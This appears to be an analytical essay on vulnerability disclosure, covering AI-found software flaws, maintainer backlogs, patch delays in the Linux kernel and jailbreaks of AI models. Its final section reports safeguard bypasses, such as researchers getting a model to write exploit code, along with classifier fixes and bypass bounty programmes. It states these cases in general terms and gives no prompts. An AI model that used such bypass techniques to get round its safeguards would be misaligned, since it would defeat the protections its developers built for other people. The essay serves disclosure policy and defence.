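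Maintainers don't hear about some flaws right away. By November, the outside firms had confirmed about 4,100 more findings than they had reported, and Anthropic says that many real flaws remain unreported because it lacks the capacity to report them. Some maintainers had asked it in May to slow down. A slower pace helps an overloaded team, but the team can't put the most urgent repairs first if it hasn't been told about them. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) found that, by September, maintainers had patched 18 of the published findings before Anthropic reported them.

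### VulnCheck's criticism

In a November article for VulnCheck, Patrick Garrity judged the results much more harshly. He counted only 217 of nearly 38,000 findings marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, and said this looked like "a staggering failure". The ledger had gained just 15 fixes in the previous two months. VulnCheck sells information about vulnerabilities, so it competes for the same security teams' attention, but anyone can check Garrity's counts against the ledger.

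Garrity's count of 217 patched flaws is probably far too low, since Anthropic's dashboard showed 629 on the same day. Anthropic has not published a reason for the difference, but it names a flaw's project in the ledger only when the disclosure window closes, normally some weeks after the patch. It may also wait until then to mark the flaw as fixed. The totals fit this explanation. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Garrity found another 4,866 flaws in the ledger that Anthropic had reported to maintainers. Adding the 217 gives 5,083, almost exactly the dashboard's total of reported flaws, so the patched flaws missing from Garrity's count are probably among the 4,866.

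Garrity's other figures also suggest more than 217 fixes. The dashboard showed 421 patched flaws at the time of his September article, so its count had risen by 208 while the ledger's had risen by 15. He also found 442 CVE records he could attribute to Anthropic, and vendors usually publish such a record when they release the fix.

He divides the number of fixes by the number of all candidates and gets 0.6%. Maintainers could not have fixed most of the candidates because nobody had reported them. Maintainers had patched about 12% of the flaws that Anthropic had reported. That share is still small, but more than half of the reported flaws entered the ledger after early September, so many maintainers may have had less than 90 days to fix them.

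Anthropic's glossary defines the ledger's duplicates as repeats of the company's own findings, though Garrity read them as rediscovery. He also questioned how Anthropic could claim that 94.2% of reviewed findings were real, up from 90.8% in May, when it was marking so many as duplicates. The rate counts duplicates as real, along with flaws that nobody will fix, so it can be high even when many findings are duplicates. It is therefore a poor guide to how many reports are useful to a maintainer.

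A stronger criticism is that Claude rates flaws as more severe than maintainers do. In September, Garrity examined the published findings that both had rated. Claude had rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while maintainers had given only 51.3% those ratings. If nearly every report is rated high or critical, the ratings hardly help an overloaded team decide which flaw to fix first.

He also noted that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 flaws with CVE records, about 0.5%, and concluded that Anthropic had exaggerated the danger. It is unclear whether that share is low. Hackaday, citing the journalist Brian Krebs, reports that about 200 of the roughly 95,000 CVE records assigned in 2026, or 0.2%, were on the American government's list of exploited flaws. The first share relies on VulnCheck's own list, so the two are not strictly comparable. A low share could also mean that users had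 installed the patches before attackers were ready.

Anthropic had not answered Infosecurity Magazine's request for comment when Poireault's article appeared on 11 November.

### Forty-five reports to curl

Garrity's last piece of evidence came from curl, a program that moves data across the internet and is part of many other products. Its maintainers had asked for reports from OSS Scanner, a free Anthropic service that searches open-source code and sends the results without human review. When Garrity wrote, the maintainers had published their verdicts on 25 of 34 reports. They judged that 19 did not describe vulnerabilities and confirmed six that did, all of low severity.

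The team later finished assessing all 45 reports, and Daniel Stenberg, a curl maintainer, gave the results in his blog post *curl on OSS-Scanner* (daniel.haxx.se). Five reports described vulnerabilities, all of low severity. Another 36 described ordinary bugs, three described no bug, and one was completely wrong, since its suggested patch would have created the flaw it warned about.

Of the 45 reports, 41 identified a real problem, though a reader could take Garrity's count to mean that most were worthless. Stenberg thought the reports were of high quality but labelled bugs as vulnerabilities far too readily. However, Anthropic had rated 44 as low severity and one as medium, so it had not exaggerated how serious they were. The curl team had also recently raised its standard for what counts as a vulnerability.

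Anthropic's own test of an early version of the scanner went much better. In Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026), the company says professional testers assessed 97 findings in 48 projects and judged 85 fit to report, 11 real but already known or duplicated, and one invalid. That test included only findings of high or critical severity, whereas curl also received minor ones. The testers also did not have to decide whether each repair was worth a maintainer's time.

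The scanner can also find serious flaws. On 15 September an Anthropic employee used it to report a flaw in curl that could, in rare conditions, let a malicious server run its own code on a user's machine. The team confirmed it within hours, cut two weeks from its release schedule and shipped the fix on 14 October. It had published only two other flaws of that severity since 2021. One such report can justify a lot of checking, but Stenberg wrote that the team might reconsider taking part if the findings stayed as trivial as the 45.

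### Companies that repair their own code

Some companies with early access to Mythos Preview fixed many more flaws. Anthropic says Mozilla found and fixed 271 in Firefox 150 while testing the model. Microsoft, another Glasswing partner, averaged about 100 security fixes a month in 2025. Hackaday reports that it released more than 1,400 in October 2026 and nearly 1,100 in November. In each of those two months, it fixed more flaws than open-source maintainers had patched from all of Anthropic's reports.

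Companies without exclusive access could also repair flaws quickly. In May, Anthropic said that customers of Claude Security had patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks with Opus 4.7, a generally available model. That is about 100 a day, some 30 times the rate for the open-source flaws. Anthropic explained that these firms were fixing their own code, whereas open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers who work through coordinated disclosure. A firm that finds a flaw in its own program can judge its severity, assign paid staff and install the fix without waiting for outsiders.

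This suggests that ownership and staff matter more for repair than exclusive access does. But the comparison is rough, because Anthropic did not say how many firms there were or how serious the flaws were, and a fix to a company's internal program needs much less testing than a fix to a library that millions of people use. It is also unclear how many of Microsoft's fixes came from Mythos, since the company can use other tools and receives reports from outsiders.

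Mozilla's results come closer to separating the effect of the model from that of the company's staff. Mozilla had earlier used Opus 4.6 on Firefox 148 and found less than a tenth as many flaws. It owned the code and employed the developers both times, so the better model probably explains much of the increase, though Mozilla may also have searched harder the second time. It could make 271 fixes only because it had people to do the work.

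A proper test would take a group of similar organisations, give the model to some of them at random, and compare how fast those with and without it repaired their flaws. Anthropic instead chose partners for their importance, which tends to favour large companies with security staff. Public models were also improving, so nobody can tell what the partners would have done without Mythos. The organisations that joined in June could have served as a partial control group for April and May, but that comparison would require repair times for both groups. Anthropic reported in May that the first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, but gave no total for how many they had fixed.

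### OpenAI's scan of the Linux kernel

In mid-October 2026 OpenAI used an unreleased model to search the Linux kernel, which has more than 40 million lines of code. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026) reports that the system found 2,308 possible flaws within 12 hours and could reproduce 1,724 of them. It wrote working exploits for 948 distinct flaws, each of which would let someone with an ordinary account take complete control of the machine. The run cost $1,213,430.

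If each flaw took one working day to check, fix and test, 948 flaws would occupy one developer for nearly four years. OpenAI supplied a patch for each, but Infobae's *OpenAI gastó USD 1,2 millones en agentes de IA para hallar fallas* (2026) points out that these are proposals for the maintainers to evaluate. OpenAI's researchers also review each one before sending it. The company began with the most serious flaws, as the kernel community had suggested. It had sent hundreds of reports by early November and planned to send the rest gradually.

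By the time OpenAI finished its ten days of scanning and analysis, kernel developers had released patches for 61 of the flaws and prepared patches for 43 more, and people were publicly reporting and discussing another 299. Others had apparently found these 403 flaws, 43% of the total, independently. Hackaday instead describes them as additional flaws that OpenAI had not found. If the first account is right, keeping OpenAI's reports private gave little protection against many of these flaws, and the reports would have repeated much of what the maintainers already knew.

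A better model can also find many more flaws after maintainers have worked to fix the earlier ones. OpenAI ran a similar search in July with GPT-5.6 Sol. The October run found more than five times as many flaws of this kind, even though developers had spent the three months in between strengthening the code.

Kernel developers increased the number of flaws with CVE records they fix in each release from about 500 to close to 2,000 by autumn 2026, according to TechSpot (2026). But the kernel has far more developers than most open-source projects, and few others could increase their output fourfold in a year.

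### Maintainers who stopped taking reports

A team can also protect itself by refusing vulnerability reports for a while. The curl project announced in *curl summer of bliss* (daniel.haxx.se) that it would handle none in July 2026. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, wrote afterwards that the maintainers felt relief within days and returned to work that security reports had crowded out. No emergency arose. He didn't yet know whether attackers had gained anything from the break, but said he would be surprised if they had.

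The OpenJS Foundation, which supports widely used JavaScript projects, followed with a pause from 17 September to 6 October. The pause covered the team that assigns CVE identifiers and handles security work for its projects, and Express, a popular tool for building websites, joined it. Gascón (2026) writes in *Newsletter #017* that reports fell only slightly below their usual volume and that there were no emergencies. The team still had a record September, publishing 34 CVE records before the pause. By 25 October it had published 146 in 2026, compared with three in all of 2025.

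A pause makes the backlog longer, but it can shorten repair times if it stops people from leaving. A one-month break reduces a team's yearly output by about 8%. If one of four equally productive maintainers quits, output falls by 25% until the team finds a replacement. During the break, users of a project with a dangerous flaw bear most of the risk, and they have no say in the decision to pause.

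The curl team later reduced secrecy instead. Since 26 October it has asked people to report flaws of low or medium severity on its public issue tracker, and keeps only high and critical ones private. Stenberg wrote that the change was entirely a response to the flood of reports, which had left the main maintainers "strained, overloaded and brought to the brink". In earlier years, the team could quickly judge more than 90% of submissions as below high severity, so most reports are now public from the start.

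He expects outsiders to help judge the reports, check that each fix is complete and write the advisories. He accepts that attackers will have slightly longer to exploit the flaws. In queueing terms, the team accepts more damage per day from each minor flaw in the hope of raising μ. This is worthwhile if outsiders do useful work and few attackers want the flaws. For a severe flaw, the extra damage would be much greater, and a handful of maintainers can usually repair one flaw quickly if they drop everything else, as curl's did in September.

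### Scanners, staff and AI-written patches

Anthropic designed OSS Scanner partly to avoid the delay caused by its own manual review. By October, the company had reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidate flaws by hand. The scanner's reports go to maintainers without this review, so maintainers have to check them and the total work may not fall. Maintainers do have some control over the queue, because they choose whether to join, can say which kinds of flaw matter to their project, and can pause the reports. An unreviewed report also has no 90-day deadline, although one may start if Anthropic later confirms the flaw. The company says the service is for teams that already keep up with serious reports, which excludes those with the worst backlogs.

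Some teams welcome the reports. Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation said that Anthropic's unreviewed reports were as good as those from people and sometimes better. He found them most useful when they included a working exploit, because an engineer can then confirm the flaw immediately. A report that is quick to check takes less of a maintainer's time, so better reports can raise μ without new staff.

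Other programmes provide people. OpenAI's Patch the Planet pays for security engineers who check findings and help projects write patches and tests, according to The Hacker News (2026). In *LLMs and the kernel security process*, Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior Linux kernel developer, lists funding for a full-time developer among the ways the kernel's security team has adapted. The team also asks finders to include a first attempt at a patch and to copy in the developer responsible for the code.

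Hackaday observed that OpenAI's kernel scan put a heavy burden on maintainers, but that open-source developers have long asked companies for this kind of investment. If a developer costs $200,000 a year, the $1.2 million OpenAI spent on finding flaws would pay six people to repair them for a year. Once the repair team has more flaws than it can handle, finding more does little for users unless the new ones are worse than those already waiting.

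AI could also write the patches. OpenAI argues that automatic patching will be necessary to shorten the time a flaw stays open. A maintainer who spent one hour checking each report, two writing the fix, and one testing and releasing it would handle two reports in an eight-hour day. Perfect AI-written patches would raise that to four. If a quarter of the patches were wrong and the maintainer had to rewrite them, it would be 3.2. Kroah-Hartman's slides put the error rate of the best models at a quarter but don't specify the task.

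Stenberg's experience was less encouraging than either figure. Some of the patches that came with curl's 45 reports were almost exactly right, but more often a person had to work through a long report and write the fix. Eleven of the 41 real problems were still open when he published the results. Even a perfect patch would not save the other two hours in the example, because someone who understands the program still has to decide whether the change is safe to release to all its users.

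## From a released patch to an installed one

When a maintainer releases a patch, attackers can find the flaw by comparing the old code with the new. In a program as large as the Linux kernel, the patch can narrow their search from tens of millions of lines to four.

The maintainer can't keep the patch secret, because it has to reach every user. But they can still decide whether to say it is a security fix, how much to explain, and whether to tell anyone beforehand.

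### Whether to announce a flaw at all

*Network Security* (Choi, Fershtman and Gandal, 2010) models a vendor that chooses how much to invest in security and whether to disclose its flaws. As Landolt and colleagues summarise the model, an update protects only the users who install it, while the disclosure helps attackers reconstruct the flaw. In a rough version of this trade-off, p is the chance that attackers find the flaw by themselves, and q is the share of users who install the update before an attack. If disclosure always leads to an attack, the expected share of users harmed is p if the vendor says nothing and 1 − q if it discloses. When 60% of users install in time, disclosure is expected to harm fewer users only if p is above 40%.

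In a later game by Canann, which Landolt and colleagues build on, the attacker decides whether searching for a new zero-day is worth the effort, and users decide whether the protection from an update is worth the trouble of installing it. Disclosure can be the best policy in this game only when a new zero-day takes the attacker little effort to find.

An example with made-up numbers shows why. Suppose that an attack would cost each of 1,000 users 1 unit and earn the attacker the same amount. A patch costs the vendor 100 to make and each user 0.3 to install, and the attacker can build an exploit from it for nothing. The total cost to the vendor and users is then:

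| Attacker's cost of finding the flaw | No disclosure | Patch, 60% install | Patch, 10% install |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0 | 680 | 1,030 |
| 50 | 1,000 | 680 | 1,030 |

If finding the flaw would cost an attacker 2,000, the attacker can't earn that back and doesn't search. All users are then safe if the vendor stays silent, but a patch exposes the 400 who don't install it. If searching costs only 50, all 1,000 users face an attack without a patch, so releasing one can only reduce that number. Even then, the patch is not worth making if hardly anyone installs it. Canann's result has a similar second condition, that enough users install the update.

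AI is making searches cheaper. Anthropic says that engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview to look for flaws overnight and had a complete, working exploit the next morning. OpenAI paid about $1,279 for each Linux exploit. At prices like that, more software belongs in the second row of the table, where the vendor should disclose.

However, AI also helps attackers turn a patch into an exploit faster, which leaves users less time to install the patch. If this cut the share who install in time from 60% to 10%, the patch in the example would do more harm than it prevented, even with cheap searches. The program in the example also has only one flaw. If the attacker can cheaply find another, repairing the first may not prevent the attack.

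Landolt and colleagues draw a different lesson from Canann's game. They argue that as the cost of searching approaches zero, the attacker will attack anyway, so vendors can no longer protect users by choosing when to disclose. Defenders would then have a head start only if their AI model were better than the attackers'. This overstates the present situation, because searching still costs something and a user who installs a patch quickly can still get ahead of an attacker who learns about the flaw from it. The two lessons are also compatible, since a developer can withhold a flaw-finding model while vendors announce their patches openly.

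### How fast attackers and users move

Landolt and colleagues, citing earlier research, report that the time needed to turn a patch into an exploit has fallen from days or weeks to hours. Real attacks can follow almost as quickly. React2Shell, a flaw in software for building websites, was disclosed in December 2025. Within hours, Amazon's cloud business AWS reported that Chinese state-linked groups were active, according to ctrlaltint3l's *React2Shell (CVE-2025-55182) actively exploited by threat actors*. The blog's researchers were scanning for vulnerable servers to warn their owners when they noticed attackers scanning for them too.

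Less selective attackers followed within days. VPN Central's *RondoDox botnet expands to 174 exploits, using residential IP infrastructure at scale* relays research by the security company Bitsight on RondoDox, a network of hijacked devices. Its operators added React2Shell to their exploits three days after disclosure, and they began exploiting another flaw before it had a published CVE record. These cases show that attackers can move this fast, but security companies chose them as worth reporting, so they don't show how fast attackers usually are.

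Figures for installation are even rougher. *Six Months After Mythos, Here's How AI Is Shaking Up Vulnerability Management* (Alspach, 2026) reports that many companies take weeks or months to patch after disclosure, but it mostly quotes firms selling help with the problem. Help Net Security's *What the AI patch gap means for enterprise security* gives estimates from the security company Tuskira that businesses commonly spend two to six weeks testing a patch for an ordinary software package, and that three to five months pass between the private report of a flaw and a working fix on a company's systems. Tuskira calls the longer figure a structural estimate, so it does not measure how long real fixes took. The company also promotes its own method of deciding which patches are urgent.

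If attackers have an exploit three days after a patch is released and a company needs two to six weeks to test the patch, the company is exposed for 11 to 39 days even if it starts testing immediately. Companies test because a fix can change a program's timing or make it reject input it used to accept, and a company may reasonably fear a failed payment system more than an attack that might never happen.

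### Seven weeks in the Linux kernel

CVE-2026-98432 shows how long a fix can take to reach users from the original developers. The flaw had been in Linux since January 2016, according to CNews' *В ядре Linux найдена крайне опасная «дыра» 10-летней давности* (2026). While setting up a network connection, the kernel could release memory that another processor core was still reading. A stranger could use this to crash a server or, in some cases, take control of it. Hackaday describes the repair as a four-line change that makes the kernel wait until every reader has finished.

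Mynavi News' *Linuxカーネルに重大な脆弱性、遠隔攻撃の恐れ* (2026), IT-Administrator's *Kernel-Lücke* and TecAdmin's *CVE-2026-98432* supply most of the other dates:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 5 October | Developers add the fix to the public kernel code |
| 15 October | The kernel's CVE team publishes the flaw and rates it 9.8 out of 10 |
| 27 October | Anthropic announces that it has a working exploit, but doesn't release it |
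| 30 October | Amazon, Oracle, Debian and SUSE have fixed packages, while Ubuntu and Red Hat do not |
| 1 November | Red Hat releases fixes for versions 8, 9 and 10 of its main server system |
| 20 November | Ubuntu lists fixes for all its affected releases |

For the first ten days, anyone could read the fix, but the flaw had no public CVE record. The change's title, as given by TecAdmin, is about memory handling and doesn't mention security. An administrator had little reason to notice the change, but an attacker using an AI model to check every kernel change for hidden security fixes might have noticed it immediately.

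Red Hat users waited 27 days after the public fix, and some Ubuntu users waited up to 46. One possible reason is that companies disagreed about the danger. CNews reports severity scores of 5.9 from Red Hat, 7 from Amazon, 8.1 from Oracle and 9.8 from Ubuntu. Red Hat thought an attacker would struggle to get the timing right, and according to TecnoAndroid's *Kernel Linux, falla critica*, it regarded the flaw mainly as a way to crash machines. Anthropic's exploit undermined that assessment, because a failed attempt only ends the connection, so the attacker can keep trying, and the exploit took complete control of a test server in 53 minutes. @IT's *【RHELとOpenShiftを直撃】LinuxカーネルにCVSS 9.8の緊急脆弱性、アップデートできないときの暫定策は？* reports that Red Hat later raised its score to 9.8.

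The scores don't fully explain the delay. Amazon and Oracle rated the flaw lower than Ubuntu did but had packages ready sooner. Ubuntu's *Fixes available in -proposed pocket for CVE-2026-98432* attributes the wait to testing, since the company tries fixes on more than 2,000 certified servers and devices before releasing them.

Many server owners didn't know they were exposed to the exploit. It worked on servers that accept connections through multipath TCP, a feature that lets one connection use several network routes. The Go security team warned on 29 October that programs written in Go use this feature by default, according to *Remote code execution on Linux systems with multipath TCP*. Hackaday reported that Marcus Hutchins found about 2.1 million servers reachable this way and saw scanning that appeared to look for the flaw. His count includes any servers whose owners had already installed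 the fix.

According to TecAdmin, no working exploit was public by 23 November, and AWS had no evidence of attacks. The slow distributors' users may just have been lucky. Users who had installed the fix were still vulnerable until they restarted their machines, because a kernel update doesn't replace the running kernel.

Ubuntu was again among the slower distributors to patch a kernel flaw, this time CVE-2026-139281, which could let outsiders get past a firewall. Root.cz's *Kritická chyba ve sledování spojení IPv6 v linuxovém jádře* reports that the kernel developers had released fixes and that Red Hat had patched version 8. Debian had patched only its development versions. Ubuntu rated the flaw as medium and had no fix yet.

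### Patches that nobody announces

A vendor can release a fix without saying that it closes a security hole, which is known as silent patching. In March 2026, for example, Anthropic fixed a flaw in its programming tool Claude Code through a public code change, but without a CVE record or a mention in the release notes, according to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Patches Claude Code Vulnerability That Could Bypass Sandbox Restrictions*.

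A security fix released without an announcement still reaches people whose machines update automatically, perhaps before any attacker has recognised it. But administrators who choose which updates to install can't tell that this one matters. Help Net Security reports that most companies begin serious work only once an advisory is public. Distributors that pick out individual security fixes for an older version of a program may miss an unannounced one, and then their users never receive it.

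Suppose that 700 of 1,000 machines update themselves three days after a patch is released, and administrators update the other 300. If the vendor announces the flaw, attackers have an exploit after one day, and the administrators install the patch after 14. The self-updating machines are then exposed for two days and the rest for 13, for a total of 5,300 machine-days. If the vendor says nothing, the administrators install the patch with their routine updates on day 90. Saying nothing then leads to less exposure only if attackers need more than about 72 days to notice what the patch does. If all 1,000 machines updated themselves, it would lead to less exposure as long as attackers needed more than one day.

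Silent patching may therefore make sense for a web browser that updates itself, but rarely for server software. It also becomes less useful as AI makes it easier to check every release for security fixes.

### Advisories that leave out the details

A vendor can instead tell users to install an update without explaining the flaw. This is enough for users who can install it immediately, but it doesn't help an administrator who has to decide which of several hundred updates to install first, or protect a machine that can't restart until the weekend.

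Tuskira gives an example of how details about a flaw can reduce emergency work. A company might have 1,200 copies of nginx, a program that runs websites, when a critical flaw appears in it. The company could check which copies include the faulty module, use the affected feature, have the vulnerable settings and face the internet without protection, and might find that only three need emergency work. If the advisory lacked the details needed for these checks, the company would have to treat all 1,200 as urgent or guess.

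For open-source software, withholding the explanation hides little from skilled attackers, because they can read the patch. In the Linux case, Red Hat, AlmaLinux and AWS published a firewall rule that blocks the unusual packets an attack requires. Administrators could use the rule while they waited for a fix, but it inevitably revealed something about the flaw. Withholding the explanation may protect users of closed software somewhat better, because comparing two versions of a compiled program takes more skill than comparing source code.

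Incomplete details can also give people false confidence. Because Anthropic had said that its exploit used multipath TCP, many sources recommended switching that feature off. Ubuntu objected that this advice was based only on a description of one unreleased exploit, and that the fix was not specific to multipath TCP. IT-Administrator reported that Red Hat had confirmed that machines without the feature were vulnerable too. An administrator who switched off multipath TCP and postponed the update could have remained exposed without knowing it.

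Anthropic's decision to withhold the exploit is easier to defend. Users don't need a working attack to install a patch, and anyone else who wanted one would have had to do the difficult work of building it themselves. Project Zero's former 30-day wait after a patch had a similar purpose. Announcing that the exploit existed still helped defenders, because it gave them a reason to doubt the low severity scores.

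### Telling distributors beforehand

Early notice to distributors would let them test a fix before attackers can read it. This would help users of slow distributors most, since they could install the fix on the day it becomes public. But because distributors would share a deadline, users of faster ones such as Debian may have to wait longer for their patch.

If Red Hat and Ubuntu had needed as much time in private as they took in public, the embargo would have lasted 27 days for Red Hat and up to 46 for Ubuntu. At an average of two rediscoveries a year, the chance of someone else finding the flaw is about 14% over 27 days and 22% over 46. At one rediscovery every ten years, it is about 1% or less for either period. Both periods are probably overestimates, because a fixed publication date might have made the companies work faster.

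Those outside the group, including small distributions and companies that build their own kernels, learn nothing until publication. They would begin testing on the day attackers begin studying the patch. An embargo therefore works best when its members supply nearly all the affected machines and can finish within days. Even then it may fail, as the Dirty Frag embargo did within hours.

Once a fix is public, warning distributors privately that it is urgent does not carry the same risk. TecAdmin says that Anthropic reported its exploit to vendors on 27 October, the same day it announced the exploit publicly. A confidential message a few days earlier would not have revealed a secret code change, and it might have led Red Hat to reconsider its score sooner. Users would still have had to wait for the public announcement to learn how serious the flaw was.

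Ubuntu gave some users an earlier fix without any secrecy. In early November it put updated kernels for its recent long-term releases in a public testing area, where anyone willing to do their own checks could install them. A company with a good test system didn't have to wait for Ubuntu to finish testing on thousands of other devices. But Ubuntu doesn't install packages from this area by default, so people who relied on ordinary updates had to wait for the final release.

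## When the flaw is in the AI model itself

AI models also have flaws of their own. For example, a developer may train a model to refuse to help with a biological weapon, but a user may find a phrasing that gets an answer anyway, which is called a jailbreak, or bypass. A narrow bypass gets one kind of forbidden answer, while a universal one works on a wide range of dangerous requests. In both cases, the model still has a dangerous ability that its developer tried to block.

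Someone who finds a bypass has to decide whom to tell, like someone who finds a flaw in software. But AI developers repair bypasses differently, so only some of the lessons from software apply.

### Filters, retraining and published weights

A programmer can often remove a software flaw by correcting a few lines of code, but an AI model has no such lines because its behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers set during training. The developer can train the model further so that it refuses more requests, or add a classifier to block requests and answers that look dangerous. The classifier leaves the model's dangerous ability in place, and further training may too.

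These repairs are usually partial, whereas a sound software patch blocks every attempt to exploit the flaw it fixes. Anthropic reports that its first generation of classifiers reduced the success rate of bypass attempts from 86% to 4.4%. But an attacker can keep trying, and if each attempt had an independent 4.4% chance of success, at least one of 20 attempts would succeed 59% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, and a developer can close an account that keeps setting off the filter.

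The best-documented repair followed the American government's order of 12 June 2026, which led Anthropic to shut off Fable 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Amazon researchers had got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic trained a new classifier that, by its own figures, blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. Anthropic restored the model on 1 July, 19 days after shutting it off, but the new classifier also blocks more of ordinary users' harmless programming requests.

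When a model runs on the developer's servers, a repair reaches every user of that service at once. Nobody has to test or install it, so users avoid a delay like the seven weeks that some Ubuntu users waited for the kernel fix.

If the developer has published the weights, however, people can run their own copies. The developer can release a safer version but can't make anyone delete the old one. A hospital has reason to install a Windows patch because it protects the hospital, but an AI safeguard protects other people from the user, so a malicious user has good reason to keep the unrepaired copy.

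### Does publication help attackers more?

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, argued that publishing AI research is more likely than publishing software flaws to help attackers. They were responding to a dispute over GPT-2, a text-generating model. In 2019, OpenAI had delayed releasing the weights of the model's larger versions because it feared that people would use them to mass-produce fake news and reviews. Critics borrowed arguments from computer security, saying that attackers would build such models anyway and that openness would help others prepare defences.

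In Shevlane and Dafoe's framework, publication helps attackers only if they can use the knowledge and wouldn't have acquired it anyway. It most helps attackers who are skilled enough to apply a discovery but not to make it themselves. Defenders benefit if publication brings more people to work on the problem, a solution exists, and the solution is easy enough to spread.

Defenders have an advantage with software flaws because programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and many machines install it automatically. AI misuse often exploits a social habit instead. In one case, criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. The deception worked because people recognise one another by voice, a habit nobody can patch. Programs that detect AI-generated material may help, but attackers can train their systems to evade them.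 Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would reduce security in a significant fraction of cases.

They also compared AI with mechanical locks. In 2003 a researcher published a way to derive a building's master key from an ordinary key. The only complete fix was to replace the master-key system in each affected building, so knowing about the weakness was of limited use to many of the people it endangered.

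Shevlane and Dafoe somewhat overstate how easy software is to repair. Maintainers have long backlogs, and companies may spend weeks testing a patch. Their argument also concerns research that people can use against others, whereas a bypass is a flaw in a product that its developer can change. A repair to a hosted model reaches users faster than most software patches, but it is less likely to be complete. It also can't take back a dangerous answer the model has already given.

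The available cases give mixed support to the argument. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026), by two researchers who test AI safeguards, describes work by one of them that found tens to hundreds of universal bypasses in two of four leading models. The bypasses combined simple techniques that were already public, so publication had evidently not led those two developers to a lasting repair. But the difference between the models suggests that a developer's effort matters as well as the difficulty of the problem.

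Anthropic did make repairs after a public challenge it held in February 2025. According to HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*, 339 people took part and four teams earned $55,000 for bypasses, which helped Anthropic strengthen its classifiers. But Anthropic had invited these attacks on a demonstration system, so the case is weak evidence of what happens when someone publishes a bypass without warning. The case of Fable 5 shows that a developer can also repair a bypass before its details are public, if a government applies enough pressure.

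In a third case, researchers at the University of Washington built Grover, a model that generates fake news articles, partly to help others detect such articles. Their detector worked, but the articles that got past it were harder to detect afterwards unless the researchers retrained it on many new examples. Openness led to a defence in this case, but the defence needed repeated updates.

Developers and testers disagree about how hard bypasses are to repair. Google says that fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", and gives this as a reason not to run a disclosure programme for them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods let a developer block a whole class of bypasses after seeing a few examples. Both may be right, since a developer could quickly block one class while others remain open. Shevlane and Dafoe's argument is strongest for bypasses that are hard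 to repair, because publication then gives attackers a technique long before defenders can block it.

### One weakness, several developers

A bypass that works on one company's model may also work on others. Suppose it works on models from four companies, and each developer has an independent 80% chance of repairing the flaw within 90 days if someone reports it. Even if all four receive the report, the chance that all of them repair it in time is only 41%. If the finder tells only one, the other three models will probably stay vulnerable. An attacker needs only one vulnerable model, and loses nothing by switching to it unless it is less capable than the repaired ones.

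In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found little evidence that developers share flaw reports with competitors, even when the competitors' models could have the same flaw. They examined 12 reporting systems run by AI developers, security organisations and databases of AI incidents, and consulted 49 experts. A 2025 paper led by Longpre described AI flaw reporting as neither streamlined nor compatible between organisations.

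The finder therefore has to tell everyone, but often doesn't know where to start. Many of the AI researchers consulted were unaware of existing channels. One reporting form had 7 fields and another had 53, and the forms classified flaws differently. Only three of the 12 reporting systems accepted anonymous reports. Only two asked whether the finder had already published the flaw or soon would, although recipients said they needed this information to decide which reports were urgent.

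Longpre and colleagues built a shared reporting system to address these problems. It has six required questions and adds others that fit the case, such as which version of a model has the flaw and how the finder reached it. The finder can then send one standard report to several developers, coordinators such as CERT/CC, and incident databases. By default the system keeps no copy, because a central collection of unrepaired flaws would attract attackers.

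The researchers tested early versions of the form with people who had found real flaws, and used their complaints to improve it. They have not yet measured whether the form leads to more reports or faster repairs. The form also depends on developers choosing to act on the reports they receive.

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI are among the companies that signed an agreement to share information privately about flaws and threats through the Frontier Model Forum, their industry body. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which grades AI companies on safety, found it unclear how the agreement is implemented and used. The Frontier Model Forum (2026) also describes voluntary briefings to governments, which may be informal. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the Forum to publish how much its members use the agreement.

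After the Amazon report, Anthropic found that several other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, could identify the same software flaws as Fable 5, though the technique that bypassed Fable 5's safeguards may not work on them. If Anthropic's tests are right, withdrawing Fable 5 did not stop attackers from getting the same help elsewhere.

### Legal protection for testers

Testing a safeguard can put the tester at legal risk, because asking a model for dangerous material usually breaks the developer's terms of use. Security researchers often rely on a "safe harbour", a company's promise not to take action against people who test its products under set rules. Barton-Cooper and Gleave warn that this promise may not clearly cover safeguard bypasses, because many companies exclude them from their security programmes.

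Companies can offer a safe harbour for this kind of work. OpenAI did so in 2024 for research on model behaviour that followed its policy, although it paid nothing for most such reports. Longpre and colleagues consider legal protection for good-faith testers essential. However, a company can promise only what it will do itself. For instance, it can't make it legal for a tester to possess child sexual abuse material, even if kept only as evidence that a model produced it. The shared reporting system therefore has a question about such material at the start and directs anyone who has found it to the appropriate authorities instead of accepting the report.

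### Private bounties for bypasses

Anthropic and OpenAI pay for universal bypasses related to biological threats. The terms are in Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026), an announcement by OpenAI (2026), and OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program*. Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe a more open programme that Anthropic started after the government order, for bypasses that get Fable 5 to help with cyberattacks.

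| Programme | Who can take part | Reward | Secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, biology | Accepted applicants | Up to $35,000 | Testers may not reveal any bypass, even a repaired one, without consent |
| OpenAI, biology | Accepted applicants | $50,000, or less for partial success | Testers sign a non-disclosure agreement, which in April 2026 covered all prompts, answers, findings and messages |
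| Anthropic, cyberattacks | Anyone | None | Testers may publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic, and may tell other affected developers |

To win the full reward in OpenAI's April round, a tester had to find a single prompt that made the model answer all five of the company's biology questions. Anthropic gives its testers free access to a version of its latest model and decides at its discretion whether a bypass reveals enough harmful information to earn a reward.

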